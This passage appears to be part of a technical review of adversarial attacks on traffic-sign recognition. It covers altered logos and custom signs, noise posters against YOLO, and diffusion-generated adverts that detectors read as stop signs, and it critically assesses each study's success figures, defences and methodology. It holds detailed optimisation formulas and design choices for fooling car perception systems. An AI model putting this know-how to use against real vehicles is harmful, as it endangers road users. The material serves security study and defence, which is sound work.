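The group also compared attacks with and without simulated views on 1,000 small images from the German benchmark. *Rogue Signs* reports that the attack without simulated views lost about 90% of its successes. For *DARTS*, the group adjusted that attack to make changes about as large as those of their own attack, and it lost 52%. Their own attack, which uses simulated views, lost under 4%. Larger changes evidently help, but when the changes are about the same size, the simulated views still make most of the difference.

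The loss is under 4% on benchmark images and 33% on high-resolution signs. Sitawarin and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures because the benchmark test did not use masks or resizing. The higher loss is more realistic for a picture displayed beside a road.

All these tests have the weakness of using the same kinds of simulated views for testing as for optimisation. Sitawarin was later joint lead author of a study of such simulations, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), which digitally placed adversarial patches on 14,651 signs in real street photographs, matching the angle and lighting of each sign. Success in simpler simulations correlated poorly with success in these scenes. Lighting and patch position had the greatest effects, and perspective mattered somewhat less.

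That is nearly the reverse of the tuning test, where brightness hardly mattered. The two studies differ in many ways. Hingun and colleagues attacked detectors with patches on real signs, and they adjusted contrast as well as brightness to match each photograph. The tuning test shows that optimising over simulated views helps, but its ranking of perspective over brightness may only reflect the ranges its researchers chose.

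Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested flat image transformations against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Success rates predicted from flat transformations agreed with the photographs to 93.5%, compared with 99.3% for their own three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene. The large errors occurred at close range and steep angles, as when a car is about to pass a roadside object. There, the flat method could predict frequent success when the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang also found that optimising a patch over views with realistic geometry makes it work in a wider range of positions, so their criticism of flat simulation as a test does not extend to averaging over views.

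### Limiting how much changes, or where

The same formula produces altered logos and custom signs. For an altered logo, the mask covers the whole logo and the size penalty keeps the change small. The attacker relies on people recognising a familiar brand and overlooking some discoloration.

Sitawarin and colleagues report that the changes are generally not very visible and tend to blend in with the details of the logo. However, they measured visibility only by the L1 norm, and they call for studies with human observers to find a better measure. Two alternatives to penalising the L1 norm did worse in the tuning test. Penalising the square root of the summed squares succeeded in at most 15.1% of simulated views, and penalising the largest single change in at most 24.4%. Both also produced larger changes by L1 norm, although that measure favours the method that minimises it.

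A custom sign starts from one of the three blank discs. Each mask was a circle, a heart, a star, a cross, the words "Hello, World!" or a combination of shapes. The optimiser can change only the area inside the mask, where it can use any colours.

The group set $c$ and $L$ to large numbers to remove the size penalty. No valid change to a thumbnail can have an L1 norm above 3,072, so if $L$ is at least that high, the second term is constant and does not affect the optimisation.

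In digital tests, custom signs succeeded only about a third as often as altered logos, even though they seem easier to make because the blank discs already get high confidence and the colours are free. The group suggests that limiting where the image can change is stricter than limiting the size of the change. The optimiser can alter every pixel inside a logo's outline, but thin lettering covers only a few of the 1,024 pixels in the thumbnail.

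The choice of mask may have contributed. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that a mask's position affects how well an attack works, and they looked for the parts of a stop sign where the classifier was most sensitive before choosing the shape of their stickers. The Princeton masks were everyday shapes and words, chosen without regard to the classifier.

An attacker who alters a logo has to keep it close to a picture that people know, so every gain in robustness makes the alteration easier to notice. A custom sign has no original to compare it with, so it can use strong colours as long as they look like a design. But the optimiser sometimes colours only part of the mask, which leaves an incomplete heart or a broken word. Later attacks that use image generators try to avoid this.

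The optimisation takes little computation in both cases, and the main obstacle is access to the classifier. The INSPIRE group, the Princeton research group behind the project, has published its code, starting images and network weights, so anyone can repeat the optimisation against those classifiers, though not directly against a car's secret one.

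## How often altered logos and custom signs worked

Sitawarin and colleagues published their measurements in 2018. They ran only targeted attacks, first on a computer and then from a moving car.

### Digital tests

The group altered each of seven popular round logos towards 20 different, randomly chosen traffic signs, which gave 140 altered logos. It made the 180 custom signs by pairing each of three blank discs with each of six masks and using ten random targets for each pair. For comparison, the table includes the 22 real signs from the tuning test, which the group altered towards 20 targets each. The simulated views are again ten random copies of each finished picture.

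| Starting object | Attacks | Success without new views | Success in simulated views | Average confidence of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% | 0.975 |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 180 | 29.44% | 18.72% | 0.951 |
| Real sign | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% | 0.972 |

The classifier gave the target label to 120 of the 140 altered logos and 53 of the 180 custom signs. Altered logos got the target label much more often than altered real signs, although the changes to the logos were slightly smaller. This is probably because the classifier gives a real sign's true class a confidence close to 1, which the optimiser has to lower before the target class can become the most likely, whereas it gives no class such high confidence for an unaltered logo.

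The 140 attacks share seven logos, so they are weaker evidence than attacks with 140 different logos. An attack also counted as a success whenever the target was the classifier's top class, whatever the confidence. The successful logos averaged 0.975 confidence, so a threshold of 0.99 would discard some of them.

In an early version of their paper, Sitawarin and colleagues argue that even a 50% success rate is high because an attacker needs only a few working signs. This argument is fair for a white-box attacker, who can test every design on the classifier before printing any.

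### Two prints of each kind on the road

The group chose two altered logos, two custom signs and two altered real signs that the classifier had labelled consistently and with high confidence in simulated views. They printed each one as a poster 30 inches (76 cm) across and fixed it to a pole, two metres above the ground on the left side of the road. A car approached from about 25 metres away at roughly 16 km/h, and each result is an average of three runs. The approach takes under six seconds at that speed, and the pipeline processes six frames per second, so a run yields at most about 34 frames.

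The classifier reported the target in 96.51% of the frames where the detector found a custom sign, compared with 92.82% for altered real signs and 52.50% for logos. Its average confidence in the successful frames was about 0.95 or 0.96 for all three.

Custom signs did best on the road, although they had done worst in simulation. Selection can explain this, because the best two of 180 designs can work well even when the average is low. The result for logos is harder to explain, because the two printed logos had also done well in simulation, yet on the road they did worse than the average altered logo had done in simulation.

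Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that a logo they chose had a difficult target class, but that should have lowered the success rate in simulated views too. Alternatively, printing and filming may damage an altered logo, whose changes are deliberately faint, more than a custom sign, which can use any colours. Two prints of each kind are too few to tell which explanation is right. The attack using altered real signs may have been easy, since the group had turned one speed limit into another.

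The attacks worked less often on the road than in simulation. This fits the later conclusion by Hingun and colleagues that adversarial patches on signs may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed.

Logos worked much less often in road tests than the abstracts of the two Princeton papers suggest. The abstract of *Rogue Signs*, by Sitawarin and colleagues, gives success rates above 95% for both physical and digital tests. The paper's road results were 95.74% for altered real signs, 95.24% for custom signs and 56.60% for logos, and the digital figure comes from altered benchmark signs. The abstract of *DARTS* gives a rate above 90% on the road, which is also true of custom signs but not of logos. The example frames, taken at about 25, 15, 8 and 3 metres, all show the intended label, although nearly half of the detected logo frames did not receive it.

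Whether 52.50% is enough for an attacker depends on how the car combines frames. A system that reports a sign after one confident frame would almost certainly report the false sign during the approach. If the system instead waits for five matching frames in a row, the chance that it reports the false sign is about 48% for the logo, while a false report is practically certain for a custom sign at 96.51%. These estimates assume that the detector finds the logo or sign in all 34 frames and that the frames are independent.

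If most of the failures occurred far away, though, the frames at close range would agree more often than this calculation assumes. The group expected its attacks to get past a rule requiring frames to agree, which is plausible for the two custom signs but doubtful for the logos.

### Transfer to a second classifier

In all these tests, the group had optimised each picture on the same classifier that later labelled it. To imitate a black-box attacker, the group gave the same pictures and videos to a second classifier it had trained. This second classifier labels 98.66% of the benchmark signs correctly. It has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, compared with three and two in the main classifier.

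| Starting object | Digital, without new views | Digital, in simulated views | On the road, better print only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 14.28% | 12.57% | 32.73% |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 3.33% | 6.00% | 97.71% |
| Real sign | 7.14% | 6.08% | 96.68% |

Only six of the 180 custom signs transferred in the digital test, but the transfer rate on the road was 97.71%. Most of this gap probably comes from selection, because the group printed two designs that were unusually robust on the main classifier, and such designs probably transfer better than the rest. A black-box attacker could select designs the same way using only their own model.

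The group then ran the videos of both prints through the second classifier and reported only the better result. An attacker couldn't choose the better print in advance, because that requires the target's output. This selection also explains why custom signs seem to do slightly better on the unfamiliar classifier (97.71%) than on the one the group optimised them for (96.51%). The higher figure is for the better print, while the lower one is an average of both.

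The 97.71% rate is for one successful poster. The digital rate is a better estimate of how often a new custom sign would fool an unknown classifier, though it is probably too low for an attacker who prints only the most robust designs.

Sitawarin and colleagues reply that an attacker can put up several different signs and needs only one to work. If each logo had an independent 14.28% chance of working, five logos would give a slightly better than even chance that at least one works. At 3.33% each, the attacker would need 21 custom signs for similar odds. An attacker could easily hide five logos among a street's adverts, but not 21 strangely coloured discs. The average confidence of the digital successes was also lower on the second classifier, at 0.87 for logos and 0.72 for custom signs, so a strict confidence threshold would discard some of them.

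Ma and colleagues argue that attacks that adjust individual pixels tend to overfit to the attacker's model and transfer poorly to others. Sharing training data, as the two Princeton classifiers did, doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes an appearing attack built on a YOLO detector and tested on four other detectors with the same training data. It worked in 55% of frames on Faster R-CNN, but only 12% to 28% on the other three.

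### A classifier trained on altered signs

Adversarial training is a defence in which the designer adds altered images to the training data, each with its correct label. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained their main classifier with a loss that gives equal weight to ordinary and altered images:

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = 0.5\,\ell(x, y) + 0.5\,\ell(\tilde{x}, y)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of a sign, $y$ is its correct class, and $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version that the training program makes in a single step:

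$$\tilde{x} = x + 0.3\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. The program moves every value by 0.3, nearly a third of the full range, in the direction that raises the loss, so the classifier learns to label heavily disturbed signs correctly. But its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.50% to 96.37%.

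The group then attacked the retrained classifier with full white-box access.

| Starting object | Success before | Success after | Success after, in simulated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 85.71% | 11.42% | 7.42% |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 29.44% | 6.67% | 5.77% |
| Real sign | 54.34% | 2.53% | 2.47% |

Adversarial training stopped most attacks of every kind. But the group notes that logos remained three to four times as effective as altered real signs, and concludes that starting from something other than a sign is a new way to get around it. This is plausible, because every altered image in the training data began as a sign.

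The evidence from logos is limited, though. The 11.42% success rate comes from 16 successes in 140 attacks. Each logo had 20 targets, so a single logo that suited the attack could account for all 16.

Logos also started from a much higher success rate. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds for logos fell by a factor of about 46, from 120 against 20 to 16 against 124, and the odds for altered real signs fell by the same factor. By this measure the defence worked equally well on both, and logos stayed ahead because they had started ahead. The plain rates are more favourable to the group's claim, since logos kept 13% of their earlier successes and real signs only 5%.

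Custom signs support the claim better. Their success rate started below that of the altered real signs and ended above it, so a higher starting rate can't explain the result, and their odds of success fell only by a factor of about six. But the result is based on 12 successes in 180 attacks, all using three discs.

When the group altered small benchmark images instead of high-resolution signs, 36.35% of the attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded, far more than the 2.53% for real signs. Benchmark figures are not comparable with the main results, so the 2.53% is still the fair comparison for logos. But it doesn't represent altered signs in general, and the defence was clearly far from complete even for the kind of image it covered.

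The training was a weak version of the defence because its images were made with a single optimisation step, while an attacker's optimiser takes 3,000. The group could not train on its own attack, which needs about a minute per image, because one pass over the 86,000 training images would have taken about 60 days on one graphics processor.

The group also tried a stronger method that makes each altered image in several steps. Training on these images failed to converge with the expanded training set, which the group links to the limited capacity of its network. With the original set, the classifier reached 96.2% accuracy but resisted attacks less well than the one trained on single-step images. These experiments therefore measure a defence that needs little computation, on a small network. Later researchers tested robust training more thoroughly.

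### What the road figures count

The group calculated success on the road as

$$\frac{\text{frames in which the detector finds the object and the classifier reports the target}}{\text{frames in which the detector finds the object}}$$

This formula leaves out frames in which the detector misses the object, even though an appearing attack fails in those frames. Suppose the detector finds a poster in 10 of 34 frames and the classifier reports the target in nine of them. The success rate is then 90%, although the car reports the false sign in only 26% of all frames. The introduction to *Rogue Signs* describes the denominator as all frames, but Sitawarin and colleagues report the paper's results as shares of the detected frames.

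*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the stricter count for its appearing attack, which succeeded in 60.48% of all 630 frames in a driving test at 20 to 30 km/h. This result can't be ranked against the 96.51% for the Princeton custom signs because the two figures have different denominators and come from different kinds of system.

The Princeton detector also makes the attacker's task easier because it accepts any circle, even when the target is an octagonal stop sign. The road test therefore mainly tests the classifier.

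It also had no control object. The group printed only altered designs, although the classifier had already labelled blank discs with high confidence in computer tests. A plain disc on the same pole would have shown how often the target label appears without optimisation.

The slow approach may also have made false labels more likely. At 50 km/h, the pipeline would get only about 11 frames over the same 25 metres instead of 34, and they would probably be blurrier. Fewer frames mean fewer chances for a false label, but a system that requires several matching frames would also have fewer chances to confirm a real sign.

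### Two small networks

Both Princeton classifiers are small networks designed for thumbnails of signs, and the choice of network can greatly affect how vulnerable a classifier is. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) compared three networks that researchers commonly attack in sign studies with five general-purpose image classifiers. The three common networks were significantly more vulnerable to altered stop signs and speed limit signs than the general-purpose ones. One of the three is a multi-scale network, like the main Princeton classifier.

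Size alone does not explain the difference. The multi-scale network is the largest of the eight, with 16.6 million adjustable parameters, while ShuffleNetV2, one of the two most resistant, has 2.3 million. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used the same attack settings for all the networks. Settings tuned to a resistant network might have worked better against it.

Pavlitska and colleagues also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. For the three common networks trained on the German benchmark, success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the network and on how visible the alteration was. The multi-scale network classified the sign as the target in 2.71% of cases for an inconspicuous alteration and 4.62% for a visible one. The Princeton group had measured 92.82% for altered real signs on its own multi-scale network,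 using prints selected for robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues did not test logos, but their results vary so much that it is risky to generalise from two selected prints and one network.

Detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which find and label signs in one network, differ even more from the Princeton pipeline. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that attacking these detectors would not be a simple extension of their method, because an altered object has to fool the detector wherever it appears in the camera's frame.

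## Posters and generated adverts that make a detector report a sign

An attacker only has to control the label to fool the Princeton pipeline, but detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN also predict whether a region contains an object. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an attacker has to change both predictions in frame after frame as the object grows and moves across the picture. They cite earlier experiments in which signs altered to fool classifiers did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A logo altered with the Princeton method would probably fail too, so an attacker has to optimise against the detector itself.

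### Posters optimised pixel by pixel

Zhao and colleagues had white-box access to YOLOv3, a 2018 version of the detector. Their program starts from a square of random noise, pastes it into pictures at different sizes and angles, and adjusts its pixels to reduce this loss:

$$(1 - C) + \beta \sum_j |p_j - y_j|^2$$

Here $C$ is the detector's confidence that there is an object at the poster's position, and $p_j$ is the probability it gives to class $j$. The attacker sets $y_j$ to 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and $\beta$ weights the second part against the first. The first part raises $C$, which is normally too low for a wall or a logo to score as a sign. YOLOv3 makes separate predictions for each cell of a grid, so the program finds the cell that contains the poster's centre and computes the loss there.

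YOLOv3 searches for large, medium and small objects separately, and reports an object if any of the three searches finds it. The search for small objects is the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels, so the group attacked that one at every distance. The whole poster is small enough to affect this search from far away, but only the centre is from close up. The program therefore changes the whole poster when it has pasted the poster in at a small size, and only the centre when the size is large. The finished poster has a pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range.

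The loss has no term for how the poster looks to people. The Princeton group's size penalty kept an altered logo close to the original, but this poster has no original, and neighbouring pixels can take unrelated colours, so the result looks like coloured noise. Zhao and colleagues found ways to give a pattern the shape of a butterfly or a company logo, but they used them only on patches that hide a real sign from the detector. They note that such patches are usually stuck to the sign, whereas the poster stands by itself in a reasonable place.

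They printed the poster 60 cm wide and counted successes as a share of all frames, which is stricter than the Princeton count. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. Straight on, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In sunshine, reflections made the rate fall quickly beyond 15 metres. When they filmed from a car at 30 km/h, the poster worked in 76% of frames on a straight road and 78% at a crossroads.

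The attack transferred unevenly to other detectors. In the outdoor videos, Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in 48.2% of frames and the related Mask R-CNN in 56.2%, but SSD, a one-stage detector, did so in only 8.4%. Mask R-CNN's rate indoors was 2%. The group's much higher transfer rates, which reached about 90% or more, come from patches that hide a sign.

### Asking an image generator for a stop sign

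A text-to-image diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a written prompt. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, found that detectors often see a stop sign in a generated picture even when the prompt has changed the features people use to recognise one. They call the use of such pictures to fool a detector the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack. The attacker needs no access to the detector and does not have to run any optimisation.

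The prompt keeps the words "stop sign" but changes the sign's shape, colour, text or pattern, or several of these at once. Sato and colleagues made 50 images for each combination of changes with each of three generators, and ran five detectors on them. All five were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only road sign among 80 labelled classes. The group also asked 82 people whether they saw a stop sign in a sample of the images. The table gives the results for DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose images the detectors most often reported as stop signs.

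| Feature changed | Example of a prompt | Detectors that reported a stop sign (average) | People who saw one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop sign | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | Square stop sign | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | Blue stop sign | 88% | 11% |
| Text | Stop sign with "hello" on it | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | Stop sign with checkerboard paint | 82% | 25% |
| All four | A combination of the above | 32% | 8% |

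The group's main claim rests on the row for text, where detectors report a stop sign in 88% of the images and 93% of people do not see one. However, the detectors processed all 50 images, while the participants saw only three, which the group had picked from images that fooled at least one detector. Participants also recognised only 65% of photographs of real stop signs, so some of those who answered "no" would have said the same about a real sign. Even so, the drop from 65% to 7% is too large for inattention to explain.

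The results also varied widely between detectors and between image generators. When the prompt changed all four features, YOLOv3 still reported a stop sign in 60% of the DeepFloyd images, but YOLOv5 did so in none. With the same changes, the average across detectors was 28% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% for DALL-E 2.

Sato and colleagues suspect that this happens because of non-robust features, subtle patterns that help a network recognise a class but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary crops from COCO and another on crops processed to remove such patterns. When the prompt had changed all four features, the ordinary classifier labelled 78% of the images as stop signs and the other classifier labelled 61%, although both had scored 93% on images from the plain prompt. The gap was smaller for DeepFloyd IF, at 98% and 92%, so the explanation is weakest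 for the generator that fooled the detectors most. The group says its experiments do not settle the cause. A simpler possibility is that a generator prompted for a "stop sign" still includes visible details that the prompt did not exclude, such as a white border or a post.

The ordinary classifier's 98% is also far above the detectors' 32% on DeepFloyd images with all four features changed. The networks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction because the classifier had to choose one of 80 classes, whereas a detector can report no object at all.

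### Fitting the image to a street

These tests gave the detectors the generated picture by itself, but on a road it would fill only a small part of the frame. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the published NDD images onto a black background and then, at the same size and position, into a street photograph. YOLOv5 generally reported fewer stop signs in the street than on the black background, regardless of what the prompt had changed. It detected one image with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another. Position mattered little for large images but a lot for small ones.

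MAGIC therefore designs an image for a particular scene, using three agents built on a language model that can also process pictures:

1. The first agent writes a prompt for Stable Diffusion. Its instructions ask for an image that a detector will recognise as the target and people will take for abstract art.
2. The second receives a photograph of the street, divided into numbered regions, and chooses where the image should go and how large it should be.
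3. The third runs the detector on the combined picture and gets a score for how natural the placement looks. If either result is too low, it suggests changes and the process starts again.

In six street photographs, MAGIC's images fooled three detectors in 79% to 91% of cases on average, depending on the scene. The best NDD variant in each scene did so in 44% to 56%. Most of the gain comes from feedback. In the two scenes where Xing and colleagues tested the agents separately, the first agent alone succeeded in 1% to 3% of cases, and checking its images against the detector raised this to between 45% and 50%. The NDD images went through no such check, so the comparison favours MAGIC. The naturalness score that guides the process also comes from a language model, not people.

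Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on MAGIC, later reported much lower figures in *AngleRoCL*. They printed 25 images from each method and photographed them beside a road from 15 angles, up to 70 degrees to either side. Averaged over all the angles and five detectors, NDD images succeeded in 28.37% of cases and MAGIC images in 22.72%. Many images worked only from the front. Asking in the prompt for a sign detectable from every angle made the results worse.

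Ji and colleagues then created a new word that an attacker can add to any prompt. A generator converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and they optimised the list for the new word while leaving the generator unchanged. At each step they made an image, tilted it digitally to one of nine angles, and adjusted the list if YOLOv5's confidence in "stop sign" was below 0.8. Adding the word raised the success rates to 51.75% for NDD and 65.86% for MAGIC. Success rates also rose against detectors not used in the training, though they remained low against YOLOv3, at 16% and 28%.

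### How DiffSign makes an image

DiffSign, an attack by Ma and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Like Zhao and colleagues, they optimise against a detector, YOLOv5, but they adjust the inputs to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, instead of the pixels. The attack can change the noise that the generator starts from and the list of numbers that represents an empty prompt, which the generator uses alongside the real prompt.

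In each round, the generator makes a complete image from a prompt, such as one for a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. The image shows a whole scene, so optimising all of it could lead YOLOv5 to detect several small stop signs in the background instead of the main object. The program therefore runs YOLOv5 first and crops the picture to the target sign if YOLOv5 finds it. Otherwise, the program keeps the whole picture. It then tilts and resizes the result and pastes it at a random position in a real photograph.

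YOLOv5 now proposes many overlapping boxes, and the program keeps the $k$ boxes that best overlap the pasted object. Its detection loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\max(T - s_i,\, 0)\big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the target sign's score in box $i$ and $T$ is the detector's confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box with a score of 0.3 adds 0.04 to the sum, and a box with 0.6 adds nothing. In digital tests, leaving out the selection of boxes reduced the success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 19.2%, because the optimiser worked on the wrong part of the picture.

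The detection loss by itself often brings back the word "STOP", which fools the detector but also gives the sign away to people. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues use a masked prompt, which is the original prompt without the part that describes the real sign. In the example, only the ghost remains. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions, then measures how well the image fits the masked prompt. One network turns the image $X$ into a list of numbers $E_i(X)$, and the other turns the masked prompt $\rho_m$ into a list $E_t(\rho_m)$. The similarity loss is low when the two lists point in the same direction:

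$$L_s = 1 - \frac{E_i(X) \cdot E_t(\rho_m)}{\lVert E_i(X) \rVert \, \lVert E_t(\rho_m) \rVert}$$

The optimiser minimises $L_s + \lambda L_d$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the similarity loss $L_s$ and the detection loss $L_d$. Removing only the detection loss cuts the success rate for stop signs to 0.9%. Removing only the similarity loss raises the rate slightly, to 88.6%, but the images then often contain the word "STOP".

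To use this loss, the program has to work out how a change to the starting noise $X_T$ would affect the finished image $X_0$. Tracing the effect through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues use an approximation that relates the two directly:

$$X_T \approx \sqrt{\alpha_T}\, X_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_T}\, \varepsilon$$

The number $\alpha_T$ is a fixed setting of the generator, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which the method treats as constant. The gradient for the starting noise is then the gradient for the finished image divided by $\sqrt{\alpha_T}$. Generating an attack takes 27 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 47 minutes for Zhao and colleagues' method on the same machine.

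The attacker can also choose the style. In image-specified customisation, the attacker supplies a picture, such as a logo or a piece of graffiti, and the program works backwards to find the noise from which the generator would produce it. The program starts optimising from that noise, so the result keeps much of the picture's look. Prompt-specified customisation starts in the same way from a picture of a real sign, but the attacker also changes part of the sign's description, for example by replacing the number on a speed limit sign with a robot.

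### What DiffSign achieved

For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, from several angles and in three kinds of light. YOLOv5 reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames overall, but the rate differed widely between the two signs.

| Target sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

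The speed limit results come from a separate version of YOLOv5, which the group trained on Chinese traffic signs. Both attacks used white-box access to the detector, so the same rates can't be expected against a car whose detector is unknown.

The images transferred to other detectors much better than those from earlier attacks. In digital tests with stop signs, their success rate averaged 83% on seven detectors that had not been used to make them. The rates ranged from 42% on DETR, which uses a newer type of network, to 100% on Mask R-CNN. When a printed poster was filmed straight on in sunshine, the lowest rate among six of these detectors was 64%, on YOLOv4, and the rate on DETR was 99%. Ma and colleagues say they do not understand why such images transfer so well.

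The researchers compared DiffSign with two earlier attacks by pasting each object into 1,000 photographs at random sizes and angles. They sorted the NDD images by whether they still contained the word "STOP". In a separate study, 121 people said whether an image contained a real sign of the target type, and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Object | Success, average of eight detectors | People who saw a real sign | People who found it likely in daily life |
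|---|---|---|---|
| Noise poster (Zhao and colleagues) | 17.0% | 21% | 12% |
| NDD without "STOP" | 15.3% | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with "STOP" | 45.8% | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 82.7% | 21% | 41% |

For comparison, 90% of participants recognised a genuine sign. The noise poster still fooled YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, in 98.6% of cases, but it fooled the other seven detectors only about 5% of the time on average. The NDD images may have performed worse because Ma and colleagues used their own prompts instead of those from the original study.

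The user study only partly supports DiffSign's disguise. Just 21% of participants saw a real sign in its images, but the noise poster did equally well. DiffSign's advantage is that its images look more ordinary, but 59% of participants still did not think them likely to appear in daily life. A driver might well notice such a poster without taking it for a traffic sign.

An attack's range mattered as much as its success rate per frame. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for DiffSign's image in all ten runs and never for the noise poster or either kind of NDD image. Ma and colleagues explain that the simulated car detected the earlier attacks too late for them to affect its decision. In their outdoor videos, YOLOv3 recognised the noise poster only from about 15 metres away, but recognised DiffSign's image from 30.

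### Advert or disguised sign

A red octagon with "hello" on it has the shape and colour of a stop sign and is hardly an advert, so a detector that reports a stop sign is making an understandable mistake. Designers may not even want to remove this mistake, because a car should still recognise a real stop sign after vandals paint over the lettering, and a picture of that defaced sign could look much like the attacker's poster.

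The user studies can't show how much the objects still look like signs. Ma and colleagues require that people not recognise the object as a traffic sign, but they asked participants whether it was a *real* sign of a particular type. Someone who saw an obvious imitation of a stop sign could truthfully answer no. Sato and colleagues asked only whether there was a stop sign in the picture, so their results don't show whether people saw another kind of sign. A better question would be whether the object is a traffic sign, an imitation of one, or something else.

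How the attacker made the image is a better guide. Ma and colleagues removed the features of a stop sign one at a time, generated three images for each prompt, and showed the results to another 100 people.

| Feature removed | Images the detector read as a stop sign | People who saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
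| All four | 54% | 16% |

People rely most on the text, whereas the detector relies more on shape and colour. An attacker who wants the highest success rate will therefore keep the red octagon and change the lettering, which produces a disguised copy of a sign. The last row is closer to a true non-sign object and shows that optimisation can make a detector report a stop sign without any of the four usual features, although the figure is based on three images. Without optimisation, the same detector, YOLOv5, reported a stop sign in only 2% to 9% of such NDD images when Xing and colleagues pasted them into their six scenes.

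Success rates also varied with the style option. For the Chinese speed limit sign, DiffSign succeeded in 82.5% of digital tests when it started from a picture of a real sign, and in 65.7% when it started from a picture supplied by the attacker. With neither, the rate was 14.6%, apparently because the generator had seen few such signs in training. The results for attacker-supplied pictures, 65.7% here and 66.9% for stop signs, are the most relevant to logos and adverts. They are lower than the rates Ma and colleagues emphasise, but they show that an attacker can start from an ordinary picture and still fool a detector that has learned to ignore background.

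Work on such attacks continues. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four other methods that use diffusion models against general object detectors, one of which lets the attacker choose the style. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, went back to optimising pixels, but with a disguise. They started with a photograph of a red camellia and added a penalty for moving away from it:

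$$L_{\text{total}} = L + k\, \lVert \text{patch} - \text{camellia} \rVert_2$$

Here $L$ is the loss for fooling YOLOv5 and $k$ sets how closely the result must resemble the flower. The Princeton formula for altered logos makes much the same trade-off. The group chose a camellia because its colour and outline resemble those of a stop sign, after other pictures, including a mountain scene, gave poor results.

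Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested the flower pattern in a simulator, on a driving system whose detector they had not used to make it. When they put the pattern on a pole in place of a stop sign, the car stopped much as it would for the real sign. When one pedestrian wore it on a T-shirt, the pattern was too small, and the car did not stop in any of ten runs. They then split the pattern between two pedestrians so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car did not stop when the pair stood still, but it stopped in up to half of the runs when they walked along at about the car's speed and stayed in view.

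## Teaching the classifier to reject what is not a sign

Open-set recognition means classifying known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Most methods keep the trained classifier and add a score $s(x)$ that should be high for unfamiliar objects. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, write the resulting decision as

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_j v_j(x) & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

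where $v_j(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ and $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The methods differ in how they compute $s(x)$. Each has its own weakness, even with ordinary objects that nobody has altered.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest choice is the confidence in the top class with a minus sign in front:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = -\max_j P(j \mid x)$$

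Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2017, and the Princeton pipeline's confidence threshold serves the same purpose. They assumed that a network spreads its confidence over several classes when an input is unfamiliar. It often does, but the method fails when one class scores far above the rest. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks for handwritten digits frequently classified random noise with more than 90% confidence.

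ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, works on a finished network and changes two things. It first divides all the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)/T}}{\sum_i e^{v_i(x)/T}}$$

The winning class stays the same, but the order in which thumbnails rank by confidence can change. The scores in this example are invented.

| Thumbnail | Scores | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 10$ |
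|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed limit sign | 20, 12, 0 | 0.9997 | 0.63 |
| Logo | 20, 11, 11 | 0.9998 | 0.55 |

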